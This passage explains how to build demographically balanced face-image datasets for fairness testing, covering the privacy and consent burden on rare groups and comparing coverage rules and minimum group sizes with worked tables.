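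For training data, the formula from Rolf and colleagues also leads to a compromise if the aim is the lowest average error. If the aim is instead the lowest error for the worst-served group, the builder should give more data to the group that is hardest to learn, which is not always the smallest.

### The privacy and consent of rare people

Making groups equal in size places a heavier burden on people in small groups. If the population above has a million people, it includes 470,000 lighter-skinned women and 30,000 darker-skinned women. To get 250 portraits of each, the company has to photograph one in 1,880 lighter-skinned women and one in 120 darker-skinned women. A darker-skinned woman is therefore nearly 16 times as likely to be in the dataset as a lighter-skinned woman. If several companies build balanced datasets, the same people will keep receiving requests.

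People with rare combinations of attributes also have less privacy once they are in the dataset. A face can identify anyone, but a dataset also links the face to facts such as ancestry, age and pronouns. Even without the picture, somebody who knows that only one person in the data is a non-binary person over 60 from a certain region can find the rest of that person's record. This is a real possibility in FHIBE, where some combinations have only one image.

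A large enough group provides both coverage and privacy, since a person is harder to pick out among 50 similar people than when alone. The two conflict when a group is small and the builder cannot find more members. The builder then has to keep a record that exposes someone, merge the group with another and lose the ability to check it separately, or remove the person and leave a gap. Builders can sensibly record fine categories, publish only broader ones and let auditors check the fine ones under supervision. The published table can show "fewer than 10" instead of exact small counts, though readers may still be able to work out a hidden number by subtracting the others from a total.

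People must be able to refuse or withdraw consent, as they can with FHIBE, but one withdrawal affects a small group much more than a large one. If one of 22 people leaves, the group shrinks by 4.5%, and if the group has a single member, it disappears. A builder who recruits only the minimum will soon fall below it, and recruiting some extra people is better than making withdrawal difficult. Higher pay for rare groups can fill a quota, but it also puts more pressure on people who need the money.

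The integer program accepts maximum counts as well as minimum ones. Scarone suggests using maximums when collecting too much from one group raises ethical concerns. A builder could set one to limit how many people a project recruits from a small community, and report the remaining gap.

### Two compromises on the portraits

The company needs about 138 portraits for each group whose error rate it wants to estimate, and its five attributes have 72 cells. It can reduce the number of portraits it needs by requiring fewer combinations, or by setting a minimum for each group instead of requiring equal numbers.

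The table compares rules about combinations. In the middle row, the company requires every combination of skin tone, age and gender, but covers lighting and pose only in pairs with one other attribute. This gives 18 combinations and 36 pairs, such as "darker-skinned, dim light" and "women, head turned".

| Rule | Groups to fill | Fewest portraits | A gap that the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell | 72 | 9,936 | None among these attributes |
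| Every combination of skin tone, age and gender, and pairs for the rest | 54 | 2,484 | No darker-skinned women in dim light |
| Pairs only | 57 | 1,242 | No darker-skinned women of 60 or over |

The middle rule needs twice as many portraits as balancing pairs only, but it covers all 18 demographic groups with a quarter of the portraits needed to fill every cell. Its gap in lighting is serious, because the program may fail on darker skin specifically in dim light. The company can close this gap by also requiring every combination of skin tone, gender and lighting. That adds 12 groups to check but no portraits, because each of the six combinations of skin tone and gender already has 414 portraits, enough to cover both kinds of lighting.

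These rules are most useful for images from existing collections. If the company takes its own photographs, it can recruit 138 people for each of the 18 demographic groups and photograph everyone in both kinds of light and both poses. That produces 9,936 portraits from only 2,484 people, with 138 different people in each of the 72 cells. Recruiting fewer people also reduces the burden on small groups. The company can also compare pictures of the same person in bright and dim light, so differences between people do not affect the result.

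Minimum counts save even more when the groups differ greatly in size. The next table uses the 1,000 portraits from the weighting example, only 50 of which show darker-skinned women. The last column is for an average that counts the four groups equally.

| Plan | New portraits | Smallest group | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the existing portraits | 0 | 50 | 536 |
| At least 138 in each group | 88 | 138 | 937 |
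| 400 in each group | 600 | 400 | 1,600 |

The first 88 new portraits each add about 4.6 to the effective sample size, and the other 512 add about 1.3 each. For FairFace, making every group as large as the largest would take 287,728 new images, while ensuring at least 138 images per group would take at most 14,500.

A minimum group size leaves the groups unequal, so the large ones still have more influence on ordinary training. But the company can now correct this with less extreme weights. With 138 darker-skinned women instead of 50, the largest weight needed to give the groups equal influence falls from 5 to about 2.
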